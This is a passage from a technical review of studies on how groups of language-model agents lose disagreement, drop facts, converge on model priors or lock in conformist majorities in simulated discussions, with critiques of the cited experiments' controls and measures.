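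The evidence on networks is weaker. The fully connected groups kept significantly less variance than the small-world groups, but their agents also read four times as many texts. The difference was no longer significant when Fadel and colleagues used the stances that agents declared themselves. Agents in the block network read about as few others as those in the small-world network, but their final variance was closer to that of the fully connected groups.

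One of the paper's authors checked the automatic stance labels and found that the errors were mostly too extreme, usually by one step. Some groups recorded as unanimous at an extreme may therefore have been "moderately for". The count of runs in which one side vanished is more reliable, because a one-step error can't move an agent across neutral to the other side. Measured by the agents' own declared stances, groups also fell below the solo reference in 98 runs.

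### What the solo runs control for

Nearly all of the solo agents' loss came between the first and second rounds, when their variance fell from 0.573 to 0.315. It then stayed between 0.31 and 0.33. The prompt changed at the same point. In the first round, agents had to word their position with a specified strength, and those with strong stances had to "argue forcefully and make no concessions to the other side". From the second round on, they only had to give their honest belief. An agent that no longer has to refuse concessions may well make some, whatever its model's prior. Fadel and colleagues acknowledge that the change may explain part of the drop, but they ran no condition that kept the instruction. The 44% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how far agents generally drift on their own.

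Small changes in a prompt's wording can have a large effect on how often a model changes its answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed a model its own earlier answers to difficult science questions. The model changed 8.8% of them when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

The change of prompt casts much less doubt on the variance that groups lost beyond what solo agents lost. By the second round, the groups had completed between 62% and 69% of their eventual fall, which puts their variance at roughly 0.25 to 0.29, only slightly below that of the solo agents. Over the next eight rounds, the prompt stayed the same and the solo agents' variance hardly changed, but the groups' variance fell to between 0.08 and 0.17. Most of the loss from reading one another therefore came after the instruction was gone.

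Fadel and colleagues advise developers to collect agents' judgments before the agents interact, partly because groups lose so much disagreement by the second round. But the solo agents had lost nearly as much by then, so an early vote mainly avoids a loss that has little to do with discussion. Limiting the number of rounds would do more to prevent the loss that discussion causes.

The agents in a good control also have to write as much as the group does. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and then fill in a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. In two scenarios, their answers shifted by 0.92 and 0.91 points more than those of copies that received the same briefing but had no conversation. Copies that wrote private notes for the same number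 of steps shifted by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than the same baseline. About three quarters of the apparent effect of talking therefore came from writing at length, and the remainder was not statistically significant. A comparison only with agents that did nothing would have greatly overstated the effect of conversation, although the proportion may be different for stances than for personality answers. Fadel and colleagues' solo agents wrote a new text in every round, so they are the fairer kind of control.

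### Larger models

The models in these experiments had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) reports a similar comparison with larger and mostly newer models. Ten agents discussed subsidies for electric vehicles for 20 rounds. After each round, each agent rated six statements, which gave it a stance between −1 and +1. In the control, the agents answered the same questionnaire repeatedly without discussion. The table gives the standard deviation of the stances, which is the square root of the variance.

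| Model | Start | End, without discussion | End, with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

All six models in the study ended a discussion with less spread than they started with, but the control shows that the causes differed. GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart when left alone, and discussion more than reversed the drift. Claude Opus 5 agents lost nearly all their spread without hearing from anyone, so discussion could reduce it little further. Claude Sonnet 5 agents kept more spread when they talked than when they didn't. A developer who saw only the last column would think Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were similarly prone to agree in discussion, although discussion made a difference to only the second of these two models.

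The researchers also tested five models with firmer personas, giving all ten agents a committed position on one side or the other. In the control, every agent in all five models stayed on its side. With discussion, only 60% of the Claude Opus 5 agents did, and their standard deviation was 0.18, compared with 0.41 in the control. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the standard deviation was 0.39 with discussion and 0.58 in the control. The GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents stayed in two separate clusters. Discussion can therefore remove much of the disagreement in recent models too, but how much depends on the model and on how firmly the personas hold their views.

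This control is weaker than the one Fadel and colleagues used, because its agents filled in the questionnaire but wrote no statements. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of reading others' statements with the effect of writing one's own. The study also had at most five runs per condition and covered only two topics, both economic.

### Facts that disappear

A stance label doesn't record the reasons behind the stance. Wan and colleagues tracked those reasons in 710 ethical cases and 1,044 news stories. The ethical cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each ethical case contained about 12 short facts, and each news story about 16. GPT-5 marked roughly eight in each as critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent received a yes-or-no position and one of four overlapping sets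 of facts, and the group then talked for three rounds.

The table covers discussions in which every agent read every other agent's text. It shows the share of critical facts that still appeared in at least one agent's text at the end.

| Model | Ethical cases | News stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

The share of critical facts lost from the news stories depended more on the model than on the network. GPT-4.1 did worst in chains and trees, where it lost just over 72% of them. Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost about as much in those networks as in the fully connected one.

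In a control with GPT-4.1, agents revised their own texts for three rounds without reading others. They lost 19.2 percentage points of the critical facts in the news stories, compared with 67.8 in discussion. Discussion accounts for the other 48.6 points, but social pressure need not be the reason. After the opening texts, the prompt contained the agent's previous text and the other agents' texts, but no longer the original list of facts. The instructions were to keep known facts as far as possible and to answer in one paragraph. In a discussion, that paragraph also has to respond to the other agents, which leaves less room for facts, and agents can't recover a fact once it is missing from every paragraph.

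GPT-4.1 may have done poorly partly because its answers were shorter. When Wan and colleagues asked the three models what a news article was about, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen 3.5 wrote 133 and Gemini 3 wrote 146. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini 3 wrote the most but kept fewer facts than Qwen 3.5.

Wan and colleagues also report that individual agents lost between 60% and 85% of their own critical facts. These figures exaggerate the loss, because the measure divides the number of facts an agent kept by the number it held at either the start or the end. Learning new facts therefore lowers an agent's score. In one printed example, about whether a woman would be wrong to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport, one agent started with six facts and ended with three, two of its own and one new. The measure puts its retention at 2/7, or 28.6%, although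 it kept a third of its original facts. An agent that kept all four of its facts and learned four more would score only 50%, although it lost nothing. The figures in the table don't have this problem, because they count facts across the whole group.

The same example shows a weakness in the measure of stances. The agent began by saying the woman was wrong. By the end, it said she wasn't, but that one last clear warning would be better. Wan and colleagues count this compromise as a reversal because their labels allow only yes and no. Stance entropy fell from round to round in the GPT-4.1 groups, and compromises like this one may account for an unknown part of that fall.

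They also report that the groups' entropy was much lower than that of human discussions. However, human entropy was high by design, because they kept only ethical cases in which the human verdicts had an entropy above 0.7, which in bits corresponds to a minority of at least 19%. The forum's users also had no particular reason to agree, while the agents had to update their views after reading each other. The comparison shows that the groups fail to reproduce disagreement that exists among people, which matters for distributional pluralism, but it doesn't show that people would have kept their disagreement under the same procedure.

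Losing facts and losing disagreement are partly separate problems. When agents were prompted to be stubborn, stance entropy stayed much higher, but they kept hardly any more facts. A dataset built from such a discussion would contain both positions but few of the supporting details. The facts that survived were also more abstract, averaging 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.33 for those that were lost. In the climate discussion, for example, "the transition has costs" would be more likely to survive than the accountant's figure for who pays them.

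Mixing models appears to help only slightly. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in news stories, compared with an average of 56.2% for the three models in separate, fully connected groups. The mixed groups kept far more than groups of GPT-4.1 alone, but most of that gain came from including models that retain more facts.

Wan and colleagues tested whether the losses affect judgment, using ethical cases on which people nearly all agreed and which a single model judged correctly from the full description. In 19.2% of these cases, most of the agents gave the wrong verdict after discussion. Missing facts may be part of the reason, but the test doesn't isolate their effect because the agents also started with assigned positions.

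### Social influence or shared reading

Agents that read the same texts might converge simply because their prompts have become nearly identical. In a fully connected group of 25, every agent's prompt contains the same 25 texts, and only the persona and the marking of the agent's own text differ. Social influence is more specific and occurs when an agent changes its position because others hold a view. A developer who hides who said what might reduce social influence, but the agents would still read the same texts.

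Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, varied how much agents read. In 448 trials with seven open models, twelve agents wrote short posts about rules for online platforms over six rounds. In one condition, they saw only the topic. In another, each also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by other agents' likes. Seeing these posts made the wording of the final posts more similar, but only by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

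The feed's effect on opinions was less consistent. Usman and Williamson measured the share of agents on one designated side that stayed there until the end. Among the four smaller models, the feed lowered this share by 3.9 percentage points, with most of the drop coming from one model, Qwen 3.5 4B. Among the three larger models, the drop was one point and could have been chance. These effects are far smaller than those Fadel and colleagues found, possibly because Usman and Williamson's agents reported and updated an explicit stance in every round, whereas the only record of a position in Fadel and colleagues' design was the agent's earlier text.

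The trials also included hostile accounts that argued for one side. Every agent read one hostile post and four ordinary ones per round, whether the hostile posts came from one account or from four in rotation. Four accounts moved opinions no more reliably than one. If agents responded strongly to the number of others who hold a view, four accounts should have been more effective. But no agent saw the four accounts agree in the same round, so this is a weak test of social influence. The feed comparison also doesn't separate the two explanations, because agents in the control had nothing to read. Separating them would require a condition in which agents read the same texts as background material, without learning that other participants wrote them.

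Hao and colleagues provide more direct evidence that agents switch answers in response to other agents' positions alone. Five GPT-4o agents answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing other answers, agents changed 37% of their answers. In the cases where an agent kept its answer, it switched to one of the others' answers 29.3% of the time when it saw them without any reasoning. In another 15% of these cases, it switched only when it could also read the others' reasoning. The answers alone were therefore enough for about two thirds of these switches.

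This influence without argument can be reasonable on questions with a correct answer, but on a question of value, the choice of another copy of the same model is much weaker evidence. Models also vary widely in how often they change their answers. Without any peer information, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

### Similar results from separate groups

A developer who needs a dataset will run many discussions and pool the results. Even if each group settles on one position, the pooled data can still be varied if the positions differ between groups. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this variety between groups in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, though with research ideas rather than values. Small groups of agents, usually three, discussed one of 20 topics in AI research and wrote a single proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per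 topic and measured how much the proposals differed.

Their main measure, the Vendi score, estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set. It starts from a table of the similarities between all $n$ proposals, divided by $n$. With $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of that table, which sum to 1, the score is

$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

For fifty proposals, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 50 if they have nothing in common. It is similar to $2^H$, the effective number of positions, but it applies to texts without sorting them into categories. The table gives the scores for DeepSeek-V3 agents in five kinds of group, first for all topics together and then as an average within topics.

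| Group | All topics together | Within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers without a leader | 8.08 | 2.76 |
| A senior leader with junior colleagues | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| Researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 2.20 |

Even in the best of these results, fifty separate discussions of a topic produced the equivalent of only about three different ideas. Running many simulated discussions may therefore add much less variety than one would expect from their number.

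Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses variety, and their transcripts partly support this. Among sessions with a leader, about 61% contained deferential openings such as "Building on..." and fewer than 1% contained open disagreement. The scores are less clear. Groups with a leader came second when all topics were pooled, but their rank within topics depends on the figure for groups without distinct roles, which is 1.66 in one of the paper's comparisons and 3.09 in another. The comparison between junior researchers and experts from different fields is more secure, since it has the same direction in the pooled and within-topic scores. Senior agents who talked as equals produced slightly more varied proposals than junior ones did (3.02 against 2.89), so seniority alone isn't the cause.

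It is also unclear how much the choice of model affects the score. GPT-5.1 groups scored 1.66, which Chen and colleagues describe as 46% below DeepSeek-V3. That percentage is based on a score of 3.09 for DeepSeek-V3 groups of experts from different fields, but the table lists 2.20 for the same kind of group, which would make the gap about 24%.

The paper's most controlled tests point against its conclusion that dense communication makes groups converge too early. When senior DeepSeek-V3 agents saw the full conversation from the start, the proposals within a topic scored 3.13 for diversity, compared with 2.67 when the agents wrote their first contributions privately. The corresponding scores for GPT-5.1 were 2.82 and 2.53, and for junior agents the difference was negligible. Private writing made the opening contributions more varied, but that variety did not last until the final proposals.

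Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made the proposals only about 7% more varied, raising the score from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues divide the score by the number of agents and report a steep drop in efficiency, from 1.03 to 0.47. But a session produces one proposal however many agents take part, so there was no reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

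## What decides the position a group settles on

Chen and colleagues got the equivalent of only about three different ideas from fifty separate discussions of a topic. This similarity suggests that agents' starting positions may have little effect on their final ones. Under DeGroot's averaging rule, by contrast, the starting opinions and the network fully determine the final opinions.

### The forecast of speed and the forecast of outcome

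Yazici and colleagues tested DeGroot's rule in 764 experiments, most of them with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each, 20 agents discussed a topic for 80 rounds. The eight topics were bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism, vaping, gene editing, ghosting (breaking off contact without explanation), remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Each agent started for, against or neutral, and then read its own last text and those of its neighbours in the network. The researchers prompted "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion a weight of 0.8 and "open-minded" agents to give theirs a weight of 0.6. A separate model scored every text, and the researchers rescaled the scores from 0 (against) to 1 (for).

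Because the prompts state the weights, DeGroot's rule predicts both how fast each group will agree and what it will agree on. It predicted the speed well. In the bitcoin discussions, the standard deviation of opinions fell exponentially from about 0.4 to about 0.1. Across 110 experiments, the halving time closely followed the formula based on $\lambda_2$.

The forecast of the final opinion failed, with a typical error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted opinions into for, neutral and against, the forecast was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only for and against, it was right 60% of the time.

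These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the program drew starting opinions at random, with each opinion equally likely, so the average of 20 agents was nearly always close to neutral. If all agents had equal social power, about 95% of the forecasts would lie between 0.32 and 0.68. The test mainly shows that many groups moved away from neutral, and it gives little evidence about whether a strong starting majority would have prevailed.

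In a further 150 experiments, most agents started on the same side. Groups discussing Bitcoin that started mostly against it stayed against it, while those that started mostly in favour could still turn against it. Groups discussing veganism showed the opposite pattern, drifting towards approval. The researchers also saw such leanings in models other than Gemini.

The prompts probably made this drift easier. The instruction to speak as someone who loves or hates bitcoin appeared only at the start. Later prompts gave the agent's character and weights but no opinion, so its only reminder of its starting view was its own last text. The stated weights also encouraged agreement. When the researchers removed the numbers and kept only the descriptions of character, the final standard deviation rose from 0.083 to 0.165.

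### A shared anchor

A rule can predict the speed correctly and the outcome incorrectly if it leaves out a pull that acts on all agents alike. Pokharel and Dantu add such a pull. In their model, each agent has a hidden anchor $b_i$, a belief that comes from the language model and never appears in the prompt:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i}\big[x_j(t)-x_i(t)\big] + \beta_i\big[b_i - x_i(t)\big]$$

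Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of agents that agent $i$ reads, $\alpha$ is the strength of their influence and $\beta_i$ is the strength of the anchor. The rule is DeGroot's if $\beta_i$ is zero, and a form of Friedkin and Johnsen's if the anchor equals the agent's own starting opinion.

Suppose that all agents run on the same model and that their personas don't change its underlying belief. They then share one anchor $b$ and one strength $\beta$. Write $y_i = x_i - b$ for an agent's distance from the anchor, and $n_i$ for the number of agents it reads. Subtracting $b$ from every opinion leaves the differences between agents unchanged, so the rule becomes

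$$y_i(t+1) = (1-\beta-\alpha n_i)\,y_i(t) + \alpha\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} y_j(t)$$

As long as $\beta + \alpha n_i$ is at most 1, none of these weights is negative, and they add up to $1-\beta$. No agent's new distance can therefore exceed $1-\beta$ times the largest distance in the group one round earlier. After $t$ rounds,

$$\max_i |y_i(t)| \le (1-\beta)^t \max_i |y_i(0)|$$

For any positive $\beta$, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so every agent ends at $b$ regardless of the starting opinions or the interaction graph. The starting opinions affect only the path to $b$ and how long agents take to get there.

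Take the five agents from the earlier examples, who start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 and all read one another. Their influences on each other cancel out in the mean, which leaves

$$\bar{x}(t) = b + (1-\beta)^t\,[\bar{x}(0)-b]$$

With an anchor at 0.9 and a strength of 0.34, the mean rises from 0.4 to $0.9 - 0.5 \times 0.66^5 \approx 0.84$ in five rounds. By then, all five agents are between 0.79 and 0.9, whereas DeGroot's rule would have left them at 0.4.

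Mirroring each starting opinion around neutral changes the starting mean to 0.6. With the anchor, the group still reaches 0.86 after five rounds, so two groups with opposite starting opinions end up at almost the same position.

The outcome is different if each persona changes the agent's anchor as well as its first text. The final opinions then depend on these anchors, though still not on the starting opinions. In a fully connected group with equal strengths, the mean opinion settles at the average of the anchors, and some spread remains. This may be why agents with detailed value profiles stayed away from the model's default in Wang, Ren and colleagues' 40-round debate about newcomers.

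### Evidence for the anchor

Pokharel and Dantu tested their model on medical diagnosis. Three agents received a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for their top five diseases out of 42. They then revised their answers over five rounds, arranged in a ring so that each read one other agent's answers. There were ten cases, with three runs per case for each of three models.

A model with more free parameters nearly always fits the data better, so the researchers estimated the parameters from two runs of a case and used them to predict the changes in the third. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means as accurate as always predicting the average change, and a negative score means less accurate.

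| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin-Johnsen | Hidden anchor | Cases where the anchor did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

The anchor clearly improves predictions for Llama. For Qwen, it predicts better in most cases but no better on average. For gpt-oss, its average score is negative, mostly because of one very bad prediction, but even without that case the average is about zero, which is below the score of DeGroot's rule.

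The estimated strength of the anchor was nearly the same in all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, but its position differed. Llama's anchors usually lay far outside the range of the agents' first answers, while the other two models' anchors lay close to it. In 77% of the Llama runs, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value, which averaging can't produce. The same happened in 23% of the Qwen runs and 27% of the gpt-oss runs.

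In one example, three Llama agents start with nearly the same probability for COVID, about 0.60, and rise to 0.93. A hidden belief could explain this, but the agents could also become more confident because others agree with them. Pokharel and Dantu compared the anchor only with the two averaging rules, not with a model of mutual reinforcement. A better test would start all the agents on a wrong diagnosis. An anchor at the right diagnosis would bring them back to it, whereas reinforcement would make them more confident in the wrong one.

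The estimates are also fragile because each run has only five transitions. The paper reports a held-out score of 0.81 for the Llama COVID case in one table and −0.12 in another. Because a diagnosis has a correct answer, the "anchor" may partly be the answer the model reaches when it considers the symptoms again.

The pull towards the anchor can't have been as strong as 0.34 in the discussions that Yazici and colleagues ran. A shared anchor also draws agents towards one another, and a pull of that strength would halve their differences in less than two rounds. The formula without an anchor gives 6.6 rounds when $\lambda_2$ is 0.9, and the measured times were close to the formula. A much weaker pull is easier to reconcile with both of their findings. A pull of 0.03 per round would move the mean 91% of the way to the anchor in 80 rounds, enough to decide the outcome of a long discussion, but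 would reduce the halving time only from 6.6 to 5.0 rounds.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment that changed the model's belief. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds, on subjects from climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. They split each change of opinion into four parts: the influence of the other agent, a pull towards the model's default stance on the topic, a tendency to answer "agree" whatever the statement, and a pull towards the first speaker's opening view. In most of the six models, the default stance had the largest effect, followed by the other agent's influence. The default stance largely matched the answer the model gave when asked alone.

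Brockers and colleagues then fine-tuned five versions of one of the models, Mixtral, on Telegram messages about climate change. The messages used for each version had a different level of agreement with the statement under discussion. After fine-tuning, discussions converged closer to the opinion in the training messages. Because this experiment changed the model itself, it shows much more clearly than a fitted curve that the prior can cause the drift.

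### Agreement with whatever the question states

A group's final position can also depend on how the developer words the question. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, using the ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about a ship whose parts are all replaced one by one. In half of the simulations, agents were asked about the statement that it is still the same ship, and in the other half, that it is a completely different one.

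Each population had 140 agents on a seven-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In every exchange, one agent argued for its view, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and could move by one step. The population ended up agreeing with the statement whether the agents started evenly spread or at the two extremes, with both wordings and both models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Populations therefore agreed that the ship is the same when given one wording and that it is different when given the other, and better arguments for one answer can't explain both results.

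The two models' agents came to agree with the statement in different ways. From an even start, Mistral agents accepted arguments for the statement and resisted those against it, while Llama agents accepted nearly every argument, including those strongly against it. This difference mattered when all 140 agents started on the disagreeing side, 101 of them at the extreme. The Mistral agents still came to agree, but the Llama agents stayed opposed.

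Some of the drift in the Mistral result may come from how the program turned acceptances into scores. Cau and colleagues describe each accepted argument as a step towards the opponent's opinion. If everyone starts by disagreeing with the statement, such steps can't take anyone past neutral, yet the Mistral agents moved past it. Brockers and colleagues, who asked about each statement and its negation separately, found that the tendency to agree varied greatly between models and usually mattered less than the default stance. The tendency is a real risk, but it probably doesn't decide the outcome in every case. A developer can easily check for it by running every discussion with both wordings and discarding topics on which the two conclusions contradict each other.

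The form of the answer also affects the position a group settles on. In *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cisneros-Velarde (2024) had 18 agents decide how much funding an item should receive. In one set of runs, 16 of the 18 started in favour of full funding. The table shows where the agents stood after 90 rounds of paired exchanges. "None" includes agents that would not name an amount.

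| Item | Model | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thing A" | Llama 3 | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| Affordable housing | Llama 3 | 14% | 85% | 1% |
| Destructive bombs | Llama 3 | 2% | 15% | 83% |
| "Thing A" | Mistral | 1% | 4% | 96% |

The position that 89% of agents held at the start lost in every row of the table. Llama 3 agents tended to compromise when they had no strong view of the item, while Mistral agents usually did not commit to any amount. The choice of model therefore changed the outcome for the neutral item far more than the starting majority did. But when Cisneros-Velarde made the agents choose from a list of three options, most groups settled on partial funding, and the ethical objection to bombs no longer led any group to refuse funding.

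The bombs example also shows that the model's leaning is sometimes welcome, since few developers would want a majority in favour of funding bombs to win. But the objection came from the model's existing safety training, so the 18 agents added no new information about human values by repeating it.

### Sudden lock-in

An anchor pulls steadily on each agent, regardless of what the other agents think. If agents also tend to follow the majority, their starting opinions can affect where the group settles, and a slight leaning can grow into near-unanimity within a few rounds.

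De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured the two forces separately in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opposed opinions. At each step, one of the agents saw which opinions the others held, without their reasons, and chose a side. Let $m$ be the share of agents on the first side minus the share on the second. For almost all models and pairs, the probability of choosing the first side followed the same curve:

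$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1+\tanh\big(c\,(m+h)\big)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's leaning towards the first side. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside field.

Suppose $c$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.1. An agent facing an evenly divided group chooses the first side 60% of the time. If all agents update at once, they see a 60% majority in the next round and are more likely to join it. The expected share on the first side is 60% after one round, then 77%, 93% and 98%, and it settles at about 99%. With weaker conformity, at $c = 0.5$, the same leaning produces a share of 52% after one round, and the share never exceeds 55%.

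The starting majority can also win. With $c = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, a large group that starts with less than about 40% on the first side moves to the second side and stays there, against the model's leaning. This is possible only if the leaning is weaker than

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{c}} - \frac{1}{c}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{c}}$$

which is about 0.27 for $c = 2$. If $h$ is above that value, or if $c$ is below 1, a large group ends up in the same state from any start.

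Gemma 3 27B showed both kinds of behaviour in groups of 50. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, evenly divided groups always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of the agents started in favour of biological sex, the outcome varied between runs, and when 90% did, nearly all groups kept that position. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, every group ended in favour of renewables, even if it had started heavily against them. Gemma groups could lock in against the model's own leaning on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with 30% for ChatGPT groups.

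A temporary majority can have a lasting effect in that region. On the question about gender, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them. The original agents had changed sides and did not change back, although they had no memory of earlier rounds. On the question about energy, adding 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

These experiments isolate conformity well, but the agents had no personas and exchanged no arguments, so the values of $c$ may not hold for a real discussion. The curve does explain how Yazici and colleagues could find that starting opinions hardly matter even though other experiments showed that they matter, since both can be true for different topics and models.

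Okawa (2026) applies the same equation to debates in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, and adds the effect of chance. The sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In Okawa's model, conformity grows with the number of agents each agent reads and falls with the temperature. A group locks in once

$$\frac{\lambda\rho N}{T} \gtrsim 1$$

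where $\lambda$ is an agent's tendency to conform, $\rho$ is the share of the group it reads, $N$ is the size of the group and $T$ is the temperature. In a very large group, the change at this threshold would be abrupt. In groups of three to ten, it is steep but gradual.

The experiments broadly fit this picture. Agents building share portfolios concentrated them in American companies, and agents judging pairs of AI answers favoured answers from their own model. At temperatures below about 0.5, groups reached a consensus around these preferences within one or two rounds, and performance fell. Groups at higher temperatures resisted this better. Mixing models also weakened the effect. When Okawa varied an artificial bias in a choice between two symbols, the final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 for groups of identical agents and from −0.5 to 0.2 for groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek.

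Some of this consensus may not come from conformity. A low temperature makes identical agents give the same answer even if they never read one another's answers. With social influence removed from Okawa's equation, a leaning of 0.1 gives a 55% majority at a temperature of 1 and an 88% majority at a temperature of 0.1. Running the agents alone at each temperature would show how much the debate adds. Okawa also estimates a negative tendency to conform for the GPT models on the task about gender stereotypes, which is hard to reconcile with conformity as the cause of lock-in in GPT-4.1 Nano groups on that same task. Bias does grow after the first round, but it is uncertain how much of that growth comes from following others.

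### Preferences that appear only in groups

In all these cases, a developer could find out the model's leaning in advance by asking it the question once. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) shows that this is not always possible. Its 24 agents played the naming game, in which randomly matched pairs each pick a name and score points if they pick the same one. The agents remembered their last five encounters but did not know they belonged to a larger group.

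When the choice was between the letters Q and M, agents without any memory picked each letter about half the time. The groups did not split so evenly:

| Model | Groups that settled on M | Groups that settled on Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 |

Chance could still explain the Claude result, but not the others. When choosing alone, Llama 3 agents had even picked M slightly less often than Q, in 2,435 of 5,000 trials.

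The bias appears in how the model responds to its history. After failing to match twice, a Llama 3.1 agent that played M and then Q next picks M 85% of the time, while one that played Q and then M picks Q only 45% of the time. The two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. By the third encounter, this asymmetry had raised the overall share of M from 51% to 56%. Agents then meet M more often and so match on it more often, and its advantage grows until everyone uses it. A version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training also developed a preference that was absent from its first choices, so instruction training is not the only source of the bias.

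In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may know this kind of experiment from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. The agents' convergence might then only reproduce published findings. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which letter will win. This reply is convincing on the question of which position a group reaches, but the objection is stronger against the claim that the agents invented conventions on their own.

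*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a follow-up with eleven pairs of words and four models, found that interaction can strengthen an existing preference, reverse it, or create one where there was none. When a preference reverses, the group agrees on the word its members were at first less likely to choose. Letters and words carry no moral weight, and the game rewards agents for matching, so it is unclear how often the same thing happens with values. But a model that looks neutral when asked once may lean to one side after reading a few rounds of discussion.

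### Restating or amplifying the prior

The two mechanisms distort alignment data differently. Under a shared anchor, the group's answer is just the model prior. A developer could have obtained it by asking the model once, with a small fraction of the compute, and the personas only make it look like the result of a debate.

Conformity makes the prior look stronger than it is. In the example with $c = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, about 600 of 1,000 agents choose the side the prior favours when each faces an evenly divided group. If 1,000 large groups start evenly divided and discuss the question, nearly all of them end with about 99% of their agents on that side. A system that labels the majority answer as preferred, as MACA does, would turn a 60–40 leaning into preference pairs that almost all favour the same side.

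Representative starting opinions don't solve this problem. If 70% of the public, and therefore 70% of the agents, oppose the side the model favours, a large group in this example locks in at about 96% against. The group's majority now takes the same side as the public's, but the minority has shrunk from 30% to about 4%.

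## When groups polarize or stay divided

Some groups of language agents stay divided. In the mathematical models, two camps can remain apart if they have no contact, discount distant views, stay attached to their starting positions or push each other away. Experimenters have tried versions of each in simulated societies. In most cases, the division came from something the experimenters had put into the prompt or the network and had little to do with the agents' arguments.

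### Instructions to dismiss the other side

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, had ten GPT-3.5 agents discuss 15 claims with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Two agents started at each of five stances from −2 to +2, and random pairs then exchanged short messages 100 times. The groups moved towards the accepted answer, and on global warming they did so even when all ten agents started out believing it was a conspiracy. Agents also moved that way when asked repeatedly without reading other agents' messages. Much of the agreement therefore came from the model's prior.

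The researchers then added an instruction to imitate confirmation bias, the human habit of favouring evidence that supports existing beliefs. The weak version told agents to be "more likely to believe information that supports your beliefs", and the strong version told them to believe only such information and "completely dismiss" the rest. The standard deviation of the agents' stances started at 1.49, and the table shows its final values.

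| Instruction | Claim worded falsely | Claim worded truly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 |

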